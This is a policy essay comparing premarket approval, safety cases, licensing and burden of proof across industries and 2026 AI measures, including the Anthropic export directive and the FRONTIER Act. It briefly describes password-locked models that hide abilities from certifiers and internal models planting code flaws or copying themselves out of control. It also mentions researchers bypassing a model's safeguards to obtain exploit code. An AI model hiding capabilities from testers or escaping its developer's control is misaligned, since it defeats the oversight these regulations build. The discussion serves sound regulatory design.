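Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the greatest obstacles to premarket approval of AI are enforcing the rules and, perhaps most important, the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. They do not claim that these obstacles make it impossible. Drug regulation began in 1906 with inspections and removals but no veto over most drugs, and regulators and scientists took decades to build the present system. A government could likewise begin with registration and reporting for AI and learn from them. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harms might occur while the government is still learning.

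Some of these problems would remain without premarket approval. Poor knowledge of the risks would make it just as hard for a court to apply a burden of proof after release as for an agency to decide beforehand.

### A certification process for models

*Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) contains the most detailed design for AI premarket approval. The scheme includes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration and is modeled on how the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft. It would cover any model whose developer planned to use more than 10²⁶ operations in training.

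| Stage | What the company provides | What the agency decides |
|---|---|---|
| Ideation | The amount of computing it plans to use | Whether the model needs certification |
| Before training | The design, timeline, predicted abilities, safety measures and security | Whether training may begin |
| Training | Test results from partly trained versions, and a plan for the final tests | Whether the requirements, the plan and the finished model are ready for formal testing |
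| Showing compliance | Final test results, with arguments where needed | Whether the company may deploy the model, and on what conditions |
| After deployment | Further tests, reports of incidents, notice of planned changes | Whether to suspend or withdraw the approval |

Before training, the company must predict how capable the model will be at several points along the way. If the model does much better than predicted, the agency can require stronger security or pause the training. Salvador argues that this gives companies a reason to predict accurately, because predicting too high commits them to expensive safeguards and predicting too low risks a pause.

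During training, the agency and the company agree on a full list of requirements for the model. Aircraft requirements are very specific. One requires emergency lights to work for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. The FAA also adds special conditions for unusual designs, including 32 for the Airbus A380. Salvador wants similarly concrete requirements for AI, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers on a named test. Where a requirement is too general to test directly, the company would write a structured argument that the model meets it, perhaps in the notation that engineers use for safety cases.

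The company then runs the tests, and the agency repeats a secret sample of them. If the model meets every requirement on the list, the agency holds a final review and issues a document stating exactly how the company may deploy the model.

Salvador rates each difficulty by how much work remains. Detecting secret large training runs gets the mildest rating, because few data centers can host them. Writing a complete list of requirements and showing that a model meets each one both get the most serious rating, for much the same reasons that Carpenter and Ezell call the lack of risk indicators the main obstacle. The fixed computing threshold also gets the most serious rating, because it will miss dangerous models as training becomes more efficient.

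Salvador also worries that companies could cheat, as Volkswagen did when it installed software in 11 million vehicles that reduced emissions during official tests but not on the road. An AI company could similarly build a model that hides its abilities until someone enters a password, get one model approved and deploy another, or quietly use a model inside the company. Salvador thinks protecting whistleblowers would help, since a Volkswagen employee defied instructions and told regulators the truth.

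### Where a gate for AI could stand

*Certified Safe* proposes one approval decision before training and another before deployment, but a legislature could require just one of them. It could also require a decision before a company uses a model internally, or after the company updates a model. The timing of a decision affects what evidence officials have and which risks are left uncovered.

If a company needs approval before training a model, the decision comes before there are any weights to steal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes moving toward such a requirement gradually. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs. Later they would have to submit a risk assessment, which might take the form of a safety case, and eventually they might need approval, as they already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological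 experiments.

The drawback is that the model would not exist yet, so Larkfield could submit only forecasts based on earlier models, not results from biology trials. Officials could check Larkfield's security and testing plans, but they could easily approve a model that turned out to be much more dangerous than expected. They would need a second approval stage, or at least the power to pause training, to deal with that.

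Requiring approval before internal use would cover models that a company keeps for its own work, as Anthropic did with its most capable one. Such a model could still plant flaws in the company's code or copy itself out of the company's control. But a company has to run a model to test it, so the rule would have to separate testing from use. Drug law does this in a workable way by requiring FDA permission to give an unapproved drug to people in a trial and a separate approval to sell it. An AI rule could let a small team test the model in an isolated environment and require approval before the model could edit the company's code or direct its research.

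This gate would be the hardest to enforce, since outsiders would see little sign of internal use. Approving the model for Larkfield's vetted staff would also not settle how the public might misuse it, such as whether it helps novices make biological weapons.

Premarket approval lets officials examine the finished model together with its filters and intended users. They would be able to review Larkfield's two trials. Approval before release matters most when a developer plans to publish its model's weights, because nobody can recall them afterward. It does not cover theft or internal use of the model, which can happen months before release.

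Premarket approval also doesn't cover changes after release. An update can make an approved model more capable, so officials might want to review it again. But if Larkfield updated its model every two weeks and each review took 90 days, about six updates would be waiting at any time. Many of them would be harmless, and some would repair safety problems that users had found. *Certified Safe* therefore proposes that companies notify the agency of such repairs and rerun some of the tests, usually while the model stays in service.

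The regulator needs a way to choose which updates to hold for approval. One option is to use the limits the developer set for itself, such as the cap on extra training in Larkfield's safety case. The developer could release an update within those limits with only a notice to the regulator, but an update beyond them would need a new decision. This works only if the regulator checked the limits when it first approved the model, much as the FDA approves some plans for future device changes in advance.

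Once Larkfield had published its weights, though, other people could train the model further on their own computers. An update rule could bind Larkfield and any known company that sold a modified version, but not someone who changed a copy privately. Officials would have to consider those changes before the original release, and refuse approval if outsiders could afford modifications that would make the model too dangerous.

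## How established industries combine or separate the four

Established industries combine the four requirements in very different ways. To run a nuclear power station, a British company needs a license, a safety case and a series of official permissions, and it has to prove that its precautions are good enough. An American carmaker can sell a new model without any official first deciding whether it is safe in a crash.

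The table covers eight regimes. A "yes" in the first column means the company loses, either before an official or in court, if the evidence is inconclusive. The license column refers to continuing permission for a firm or site, and the last column refers to an official decision in favor of a particular plant, vehicle or product.

| Regime | Must the company prove safety? | Must it write a safety case? | Does it need a license? | Must an official approve first? |
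|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK nuclear power stations | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK offshore oil and gas installations | Yes | Yes | Yes, to extract oil or gas | Yes |
| UK onshore major-hazard sites | In court, yes; before opening, no | Yes | No | No, but new sites must wait |
| UK main-line train operators | Yes | No, since 2006 | Yes | Yes, for new types of train |
| US cars (crash safety) | No | No | No | No |
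| US infant cribs | No | No | No | No |
| UK automated vehicles | Yes | Not in the Act itself | Yes, if nobody on board is in charge | Yes |
| California driverless cars | Yes | Proposed in 2025 | Yes | Yes |

By the same test, full FDA approval of a medical device would count as an affirmative safety requirement and as premarket approval, but not as a safety case requirement or licensing. American merger notification would count as none of the four, despite its waiting period.

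### UK nuclear power: four separate instruments

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which oversees nuclear safety in Great Britain, grants a license to a named company for a particular site. According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), the applicant must show that the site is suitable and that its own organization can manage nuclear safety there. The license has no end date, and the company cannot transfer it. Anyone who takes over an existing power station needs a new license, even if the reactor stays the same.

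ONR does not need the main safety case, the pre-construction safety report that justifies building the plant, until the company is ready to start construction that affects nuclear safety. At the licensing stage, ONR looks for a suitable schedule of submissions leading up to that report. It sees an advantage in granting the license early, because the license conditions then govern how the company develops the rest of its safety case. Under an earlier ONR procedure, *The Processing of Licence Applications for New Nuclear Sites*, ONR had to be satisfied with the safety case for the installation before granting the license.

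Even at this early stage, ONR will not license a new power station whose design falls short of British standards, and it refuses to take on an application if nobody has reviewed the design or plans to review it. But to judge a design fundamentally adequate, ONR needs much less than the detailed safety case required before concrete is poured.

ONR grants permission to proceed in steps, at what it calls hold points. ONR's *Regulatory Requirements for New Build* (2024) gives the first major hold point as pouring the first concrete for the "nuclear island", the part of the plant that contains the reactor. Later hold points typically cover commissioning, including the arrival of nuclear fuel, and the first time the reactor sustains a chain reaction. At each one, the company submits a safety case for the next step and cannot proceed until ONR finds the case adequate. ONR can therefore refuse a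 step without changing the license.

The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gets its legal power to set and release hold points from the license. Every license has 36 standard conditions, and ONR does this using six powers written into them, such as giving or withholding consent.

The company bears the burden of proof throughout. If its safety case is unconvincing, it cannot build or run the plant, and if it were prosecuted, section 40 of the 1974 Act would require it to prove that it had done everything reasonably practicable.

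A reactor designer can also ask ONR to assess a design before anyone has chosen a site. This Generic Design Assessment is voluntary and has no basis in statute. It has three steps of increasing detail. A design that passes all three receives a Design Acceptance Confirmation, whose conclusions are generally valid for ten years.

In 2017, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gave Hitachi-GE a Design Acceptance Confirmation for its UK ABWR reactor. The confirmation does not guarantee permission to build the reactor anywhere, and a developer must first get a site license. Hitachi suspended its plan to build the reactor at Wylfa in Wales in 2019, and no UK ABWR was licensed or built.

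ONR has good reasons not to treat its acceptance of a design as a license. The designer may never operate a plant, so ONR has learned little about whether the eventual operator can run one. ONR also assesses the design for an imagined site, and the real one may have stronger earthquakes or a higher risk of flooding. Acceptance does lower the designer's commercial risk. ONR ranks the routes to a license by project risk, from "lowest" for a company that arrives with a completed three-step assessment to "very high" for one whose design review begins only during licensing.

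An AI regulator could do something similar with a widely used model. It might accept Larkfield's model with a specified set of filters, then decide separately whether each company that wanted to host the model could be trusted to keep the filters running.

### Offshore, the regulator accepts the case

In July 1988 an explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. The official inquiry, led by the judge Lord Cullen, recommended that every offshore installation have a safety case and that safety regulation be moved out of the Department of Energy, which also promoted oil production. The government transferred safety regulation to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

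Under the current rules, which date from 2015, the operator of a new production platform must send its safety case to the regulator at least six months before starting up, and the owner of a mobile drilling rig must do so at least three months before moving the rig into place. Neither may go ahead until the regulator has accepted the case. The safety case must show that the company has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed the risks and taken suitable measures to control them.

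The duty lasts as long as the installation does. Operators must review their safety cases at least every five years, and a revision that makes a material change takes effect only when the regulator accepts it. Even dismantling a fixed platform requires an accepted revision. The regulator can order a company to revise its case. If the revision is not good enough, the regulator can suspend the case, and the installation must then stop operating.

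An installation needs full approval, but some smaller steps have weaker requirements. Before designing a new platform in detail, the operator must notify the regulator and take account of its comments, but does not need approval. Before drilling a well from a platform, the operator must give 21 days' notice and may go ahead unless the regulator objects, which is a notify-and-wait rule.

A petroleum license is separate from a safety case and gives a company the right to search for and extract oil and gas in a certain area. IMCA's *Revised UK Offshore Regulations*, a notice from a trade body for marine contractors, explains that since 2015 the licensing authority has had to consider a licensee's safety and environmental performance, so safety affects who gets a license. A firm that only hires out drilling rigs needs an accepted safety case but no petroleum license.

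### Onshore, the regulator examines the report

Chemical plants and fuel depots that hold the largest quantities of dangerous substances must submit a "safety report", which has much the same purpose as an offshore safety case. According to Britton, in *The Regulators Approach to Assessing COMAH Safety Reports*, operators use it to demonstrate that they have identified the major hazards and taken the measures needed to prevent accidents. Britton, an HSE official, described the scheme shortly before its first version took effect in 1999.

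Under *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015*, an operator may not start building or operating a new site, or make modifications that change the stock of dangerous substances, until it has received the conclusions of the regulator's examination of its safety report. The offshore rules instead require the regulator to have accepted the safety case.

*The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* require the regulator either to communicate its conclusions on a site's safety report or, if necessary, to prohibit operation. HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)* gives the ground for prohibition as evidence that the operator's measures are "seriously deficient". Britton wrote that a site's continued operation "does not depend on the acceptance of the safety report", although a new site faces a "statutory hold point" before construction and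 again before opening.

The regulator does not approve onshore safety reports. An operator that receives critical conclusions but no prohibition has met the condition for opening. The rules still make a new site wait, sometimes for months. Britton expected the regulator to need at least three months before construction, unless it and the operator had talked early, and up to six months before operation. HSE aims to respond to revised reports within four months, or six if the changes are more significant.

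The burden of proof shifts from the regulator to the company over the life of the site. To stop a plant from opening, inspectors need first-hand evidence of a serious deficiency, and an inconclusive report is not enough. Britton expected them to visit the site and check the facts before issuing a prohibition. If the company later faces prosecution for exposing people to risk, section 40 requires it to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

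These rules do not create a license either. The site usually needs consent from the local planning authority to keep dangerous substances, but the authority mainly considers whether the location is suitable.

### Cars and cribs: the maker certifies

American carmakers certify their own products. Under a 1966 law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for features such as brakes, seat belts and crash protection. The manufacturer chooses how to test its design and attaches a label declaring that the car meets the standards. NHTSA does not approve the car before sale. It buys some models from dealers and tests them, investigates complaints, and can order a recall. If the company contests the order, the government has to prove that the car breaks a standard or has a safety defect.

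Self-certification depends on a specific, measurable standard. The crash standards limit the forces on a test dummy in a collision at a set speed, so two laboratories can run the same test and compare results. Larkfield could not attach a comparable label to its model, because no standard specifies how much help with biology a model may give or how to measure that help.

Congress tightened the rules for children's products in 2008, after dangerous toys and cribs had injured and killed children. A company that makes or imports infant cribs must now have samples tested by a laboratory that the Consumer Product Safety Commission recognizes. If the samples pass, the company certifies that the crib meets the federal standard. The commission does not approve the crib, and to force a recall it must show that one is justified.

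The arrangement for cribs is stricter than the one for cars in one respect, because an outsider must run the tests. It places a burden of production on the maker but no burden of persuasion. A crib that fails cannot lawfully be sold, so the laboratory acts as a private gatekeeper, but it only checks the crib against a published standard. Nobody has to decide whether the crib is safe in ways the standard does not cover. The laboratory holds the official permission in this system.

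### Automated vehicles: two permissions or one

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 separates permission for the vehicle from permission for the operator. The government authorizes a vehicle if it is satisfied that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and the Act requires ministers to aim for authorized vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company, probably the manufacturer in most cases, is responsible for how each authorized vehicle drives.

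Some of these vehicles will have a person on board who can take over. Others will carry only passengers, or nobody, and the Act provides for licensed operators for those vehicles. The operators' duties could include monitoring the journey remotely and dealing with breakdowns. The government could withdraw one operator's license without withdrawing the vehicle's authorization, so another licensed operator could still run the same model.

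California combines licensing and product approval in its permits for self-driving vehicles. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues manufacturers separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. State law requires a manufacturer seeking a deployment permit to have done enough testing to satisfy the department that its vehicles are safe, which puts the burden of showing safety on the company. The permit is issued to the company but also names the vehicles and the conditions under which they may drive. A company that wants to charge passengers for rides needs a further permit from the state's utilities commission.

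Suspending a driverless permit in California affects both the company and its vehicles. In October 2023, a car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian whom another car had just struck, then dragged her along the road. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented what happened. That single suspension addressed the department's concerns about both the vehicle and the company.

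Britain and California are also moving toward safety cases at different speeds. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not require one and leaves the contents of an application to later regulations. The Law Commissions, the law-reform bodies whose proposals led to the Act, had recommended that each applicant submit a safety case. California's older rules required a summary of testing and a safety assessment. In April 2025 the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed requiring a safety case in the application. Lawmakers in both places decided that companies needed permission well before settling what form the safety argument should take.

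### Testing two published claims

*Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, argues that frontier models should face mandatory review because the United States already vets "cars, medicines, and nuclear technology" before they reach the public. This is right about medicines and about nuclear reactors, which need licenses from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but wrong about the crash safety of cars, because the manufacturer certifies the car and the government checks some models afterward.

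Carmakers do need federal approval in some cases. The Environmental Protection Agency must certify a new model's emissions before it can go on sale. A carmaker also needs NHTSA's permission to sell a limited number of vehicles that do not meet a safety standard, for instance because they have no steering wheel. Ordinary cars do not need federal approval of safety equipment such as airbags before sale.

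Sexton's case for reviewing AI models does not depend on the car example, because the other two examples support it. But the car example, described correctly, is evidence against it. American road crashes kill well over 30,000 people a year, yet Congress has preferred standards, self-certification and recalls. Advocates of premarket approval for AI have to explain why AI differs from cars. The best explanation is probably that AI has no equivalent of the crash-test standards and that a company cannot recall model weights once it has published them.

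Buhl and colleagues make the other claim, that in nuclear power, onshore and offshore petrochemicals, and rail, a company gets its license to build or run a facility only after the regulator has approved its safety case. This is fairly accurate for offshore installations, if "license" means permission to operate rather than the petroleum license. But at onshore sites, the regulator examines the safety report without approving it and does not issue a license.

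Rules made in 2000 required British train operators to have an accepted safety case before they could run services. In 2006 new rules replaced the safety case with a safety certificate, which the Office of Rail and Road issues if the company has an adequate safety management system. The certificate resembles a license because it is about how the company is run. Operators usually need a separate operating license too, and new types of train need authorization before they enter service.

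Even in the nuclear industry, the UK regulator ONR can now grant a site license before it has seen the pre-construction safety case. It must still approve that safety case before construction begins.

These corrections barely weaken the main argument of Buhl and colleagues, that a regulator can use safety cases to judge whether a company has done enough. Onshore sites may even strengthen it, because operators of hundreds of hazardous plants have submitted these reports for years without any system of approval. That makes a requirement to write a safety case look easier to adopt than the nuclear example suggests. The record of these industries is weaker evidence for requiring approval itself.

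### The case for keeping them together

Legislators can therefore separate the four requirements, but some combinations may still work much better than any of the requirements alone. The best argument for combining them is that each has a weakness that another makes up for.

A burden of proof that only a court enforces may come too late. Suppose Larkfield is worth $10 billion, and its new model has a 5% chance of causing $200 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. But the company cannot lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is 5% of $10 billion, or $500 million. If the release would earn $1 billion, the owners would expect to profit even if they were certain to lose every lawsuit. Applying the same burden before release would stop them, because they could not show that the risk was low.

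British nuclear law addresses this with liability rules as well as approval requirements. Operators are liable for nuclear damage without proof of fault, up to limits set in legislation, and ONR will not normally grant a license until it confirms that the operator holds approved insurance or other funds to pay claims. Requiring Larkfield to carry insurance would narrow the gap between its losses and everyone else's, although no insurer is likely to cover $200 billion.

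Requiring a company to prove safety, without requiring approval before release, can also work before any harm occurs if a regulator may demand the company's evidence at any time and order it to stop. This partly answers the argument for bundling the two requirements. It works well for a chat service, which Larkfield can switch off within hours, but it fails once Larkfield has published the model's weights or if harm occurs before the inquiry ends.

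Placing the burden of proof on the company and requiring approval before it proceeds are most useful together at steps that are hard to reverse. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) chooses its hold points partly for this reason. A company may clear the ground and put up ordinary buildings before it has a license, but it must stop before pouring the first concrete that matters for nuclear safety, because a mistake there could affect the reactor for the rest of its life. The equivalent step for an AI developer is publishing a model's weights.

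A premarket review also needs to put the burden of proof on the developer. If it worked like merger review, where the regulator has to make the case for blocking a deal, models with inconclusive safety evidence would get through. The waiting period would still have some value, as it does for onshore sites.

Safety cases have a different weakness. A company can write a bad one without consequences if nobody competent has to read it. In September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, found that the aircraft's safety case, finished the year before, had missed the dangers that caused the fire. The people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and treated the work largely as paperwork.

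The Nimrod disaster is strong evidence that writing a safety case does not make people think hard about safety. It is weaker evidence for requiring approval, because the Ministry of Defence had accepted the aircraft's safety case. The case needed a skeptical reviewer who knew enough to find its gaps, and an acceptance procedure does not guarantee one.

At onshore sites, a report can have effects even though nobody formally accepts it. Britton describes assessors who read each report at least once, examine selected parts in detail and use what they learn to plan five years of inspections. The inspectors later check whether the site matches the report, which gives the company some reason to write it accurately. For AI, a regulator could read a developer's safety case, then test the model and visit the company to see whether the filters and security described in the case exist.

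A burden of proof gives a company a reason to write a good safety case, because the company has to persuade someone. A safety case does less to support a burden of proof. It makes the evidence easier to judge, but the FDA has judged drugs and devices for decades using its own application formats, and employers defend themselves under section 40 with ordinary witnesses and documents.

Licensing is the least closely tied to the others. It has little need for a burden of proof about products, and many licenses depend on an exam, a fee or an auction. An approval requirement can also exist without a license. The hold points in nuclear power get their legal force from license conditions, but the offshore rules create an equally strong approval requirement directly, and it binds rig owners who have no petroleum license. Whether to put an approval requirement inside a license is mostly a choice about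 how to draft the law, and people who assume that AI approval must come with a licensing system are probably generalizing from industries that happened to develop that way.

One good reason to join a license to a safety case is that some arguments for safety depend on what the company will do in the future. If Larkfield argues that its model is too weak to help a novice build a biological weapon, the argument holds no matter who runs the service, as long as nobody makes the model more capable. If it argues that its filters will catch dangerous requests, the argument depends on Larkfield continuing to pay for the filters, update them and watch for people who get past them. A regulator would then have a reason to ask whether the company is competent and solvent, and to ask again if someone buys it. British nuclear law requires a new license whenever a site changes hands, because the new owner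 could run the same reactor much less safely.

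## What current AI laws and proposals require

Most AI laws now in force rely on disclosure. Developers must publish their safety policies, describe each new model and report serious incidents, but no official checks whether a model is safe enough before release. Disclosure is not one of the four requirements, but it can provide evidence for any of them. The main exception is China, where officials decide whether a public chatbot may launch. In the United States, the strongest intervention of 2026 used export-control law, and people still disagree about whether it created a licensing system.

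### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, 2026. Most of it concerns protecting government networks and critical infrastructure from cyberattacks, but section 3 deals with frontier models. It directs agencies to build a classified test of how well AI models can hack, and the director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early.

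The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows up to 30 days of government access before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners. Public release may come much later. If Larkfield planned to give its model to banks and hospitals on June 1 and release it publicly on July 1, officials could start testing as early as May 2.

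Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Officials could not cite section 3 as the legal basis for a license, but the disclaimer does not limit their existing powers under other laws. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

The order alone imposes none of the four requirements. Larkfield could decline to take part and release its model without breaking any rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing or preclearance, and warns of gaps if major developers do not take part.

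The administration finished the framework in August without publishing it. People briefed on its contents told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), that it covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. That excludes open models, whose release nobody can reverse. The framework does not clearly define the "state-of-the-art" abilities or national security risks that bring a model within it. During the 30 days, the company must limit its employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and log who uses it. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Tests are more informative on a nearly finished model, but by then someone could have had months to steal it.

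The White House had not published its framework for testing AI models as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

### An export license for one company

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before letting any foreign national use either model, including foreign employees at its American offices. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI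 models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The Commerce Department usually controls an export by publishing a rule. It can also use an "is-informed" letter to privately notify one company that particular exports need a license, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. The Anthropic letter was far broader, because it covered every foreign national in every country.

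The directive's legal basis is uncertain. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about exports that might reach foreign military intelligence services. But it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if it transfers no technology or source code. A bill pending in Congress would extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked that power. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) found the legal framework plausible on its face, but considered it far from clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

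The two sides also disagreed about the facts. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. In Rozenshtein's account of the government's side, David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly turned to the export control as a last resort when Anthropic refused. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company later tested could reproduce the exploit, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the researchers had found a gap in the safeguards but had not shown that Fable 5 gave attackers any new ability.

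On June 26 the department let selected American organizations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access to both models the next day. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters saw Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, which recorded Anthropic's commitments on these two models and future ones. In it, the department reserved the right to reimpose "a license requirement" if Anthropic broke those commitments or circumstances changed.

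OpenAI received no such order. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and it said the government had asked it to start that way. A CNN report carried by KEYT cited a memo in which Sam Altman told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer". The administration cleared a broad launch in July.

### Whether this was licensing

Critics with very different politics concluded that the result was a licensing system. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, called it a "licensing system in disguise" and thought it might be worse than an open one, because an agency like the FDA has to give reasons that others can dispute, whereas Anthropic had to negotiate in private. Adam Conner made a similar argument from the left in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026),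 published by the Center for American Progress, and again in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published by Lawfare. Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but argues that the steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public may have it.

Dean Ball, who briefly worked on AI policy for the Trump administration and co-wrote the 2025 proposal for rules based on company size, complained that "AI is licensed now, but the requirements change constantly and are always a secret." Fortune's newsletter quoted him in *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* (2026).

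Administration officials deny this. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* (2026) reported that they had already walked back Kevin Hassett's comparison with the FDA in May. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) quoted a White House official who told CNBC in July that the White House does not approve releases and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau that oversees export controls, told a House committee that the directive was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and pointed to the June order as the current framework for releases.

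Other official remarks are hard to reconcile with the denial. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026). When a congressman asked at the hearing whether the government could compel the next lab to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary path (S&P Global, 2026).

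The critics are literally right about Anthropic between June 12 and June 30. It needed a license (the word used in the letter), and serving foreign users without one would have been a crime. But the license covered only access by foreign nationals to two models. Anthropic could still train new models, sell its older ones and, legally at least, offer the two restricted models to Americans. Nobody needed official permission to be an AI developer. Since July 1, no AI company has needed a license of this kind, though the threat to impose one remains.

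The threat's effect on other companies depends on what they think triggered it. Londoño infers that companies that do not submit to the voluntary tests will probably face retaliation. The episode is weak evidence for that, because Anthropic had submitted. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of attacks on the safeguards by the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others before the launch. According to Sacks, the company's offense was refusing a request after release. A cautious developer might conclude that taking part in testing offers little protection and that agreeing to whatever officials later ask offers more. OpenAI's decision to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks later is consistent with that conclusion, although OpenAI may also have thought the limits sensible.

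The four questions give a more exact description than "licensing" does.

- *Burden of proof.* The department published no evidence when it acted, and Anthropic's models stayed offline until officials were satisfied. Anthropic therefore bore the cost of the doubt, as it would under affirmative safety. But officials never stated a standard, so the company could not know what it had to show. Anthropic argued that if one narrow way around a model's safeguards justified a recall, no developer could release anything. Its objection was to the standard of proof, and the company did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair process set by statute.
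- *Safety case.* Nobody required one. Anthropic published an account of its safeguards and tests, but it chose the form and the timing.
- *License.* Anthropic needed one for 18 days, for one kind of access. OpenAI never did.
- *Approval before release.* Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so the directive worked as a recall. GPT-5.6 came much closer to premarket approval. Its public launch waited for an official yes, although no law obliged OpenAI to wait.

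Conner and Londoño therefore object mostly to premarket approval, one model at a time, which the government can enforce by threatening to require an export license. The distinction between this and licensing developers affects which remedy would help. Anthropic's fitness to develop AI was not in dispute, so clear criteria for who may hold a license would not have helped it. Written reasons, a deadline and review by a judge would have, but export law offers little of this. The Export Control Reform Act exempts most of the Commerce Department's work under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, including the usual duty to give a license holder notice and a chance to comply.

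### The FRONTIER Act: licenses for assessors

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925) in the U.S. House in July 2026. The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and those in higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model at or before release; report critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours |
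| Large | A frontier developer with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit of whether it does; register with the government; report on risks from internal use |
| Very large | A frontier developer with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire an independent verification organization (IVO) to judge whether its framework and safeguards are good enough |

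The yearly audit checks whether Larkfield followed its framework, so an auditor could correctly report full compliance with a weak one. The IVO has to decide whether the framework and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A very useful model may therefore carry more risk than a trivial one, as in the earlier formula for benefit and loss.

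Only the assessors need a license. An applicant must demonstrate its independence from the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests and methods. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new post, must find every part of the plan adequate before granting the license. If a model that the assessor verified falls short, the assessor loses its license unless it demonstrates that it reported the weakness and that the developer ignored its advice. The bill puts a burden of persuasion on the assessors but requires much less of the companies they assess.

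Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless they have paid a fee and have a current statement on file that identifies the company and its main owners. No official has to approve the statement, so this is registration, although it would count as a license under the Administrative Procedure Act's broad definition.

Suppose Larkfield falls in the top tier and releases its model on Monday. It must publish the results of its risk assessments by then, including both biology trials if it ran them under its framework. An IVO reports on the company at least every six months. If the IVO finds the safeguards inadequate, the model stays on sale, but the IVO recommends corrections and Larkfield has 14 days to describe what it has done or plans to do. The IVO gives its opinion of that response within another seven days, and the government receives both.

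The bill lists penalties for failing to hire an assessor, denying it access, withholding reports or making misrepresentations, but not for receiving an unfavorable assessment. However, the Under Secretary must also write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, and those could be strict. The company does not have to present a structured argument that its model is safe. Apart from the assessors' licenses, the bill contains none of the four requirements.

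#### Suspending a model

The Secretary of Commerce can order a developer to stop or limit its training, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An IVO that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination. If the danger is too urgent for advance notice, the Secretary may issue the order first and offer the developer a chance to fix the problem afterward.

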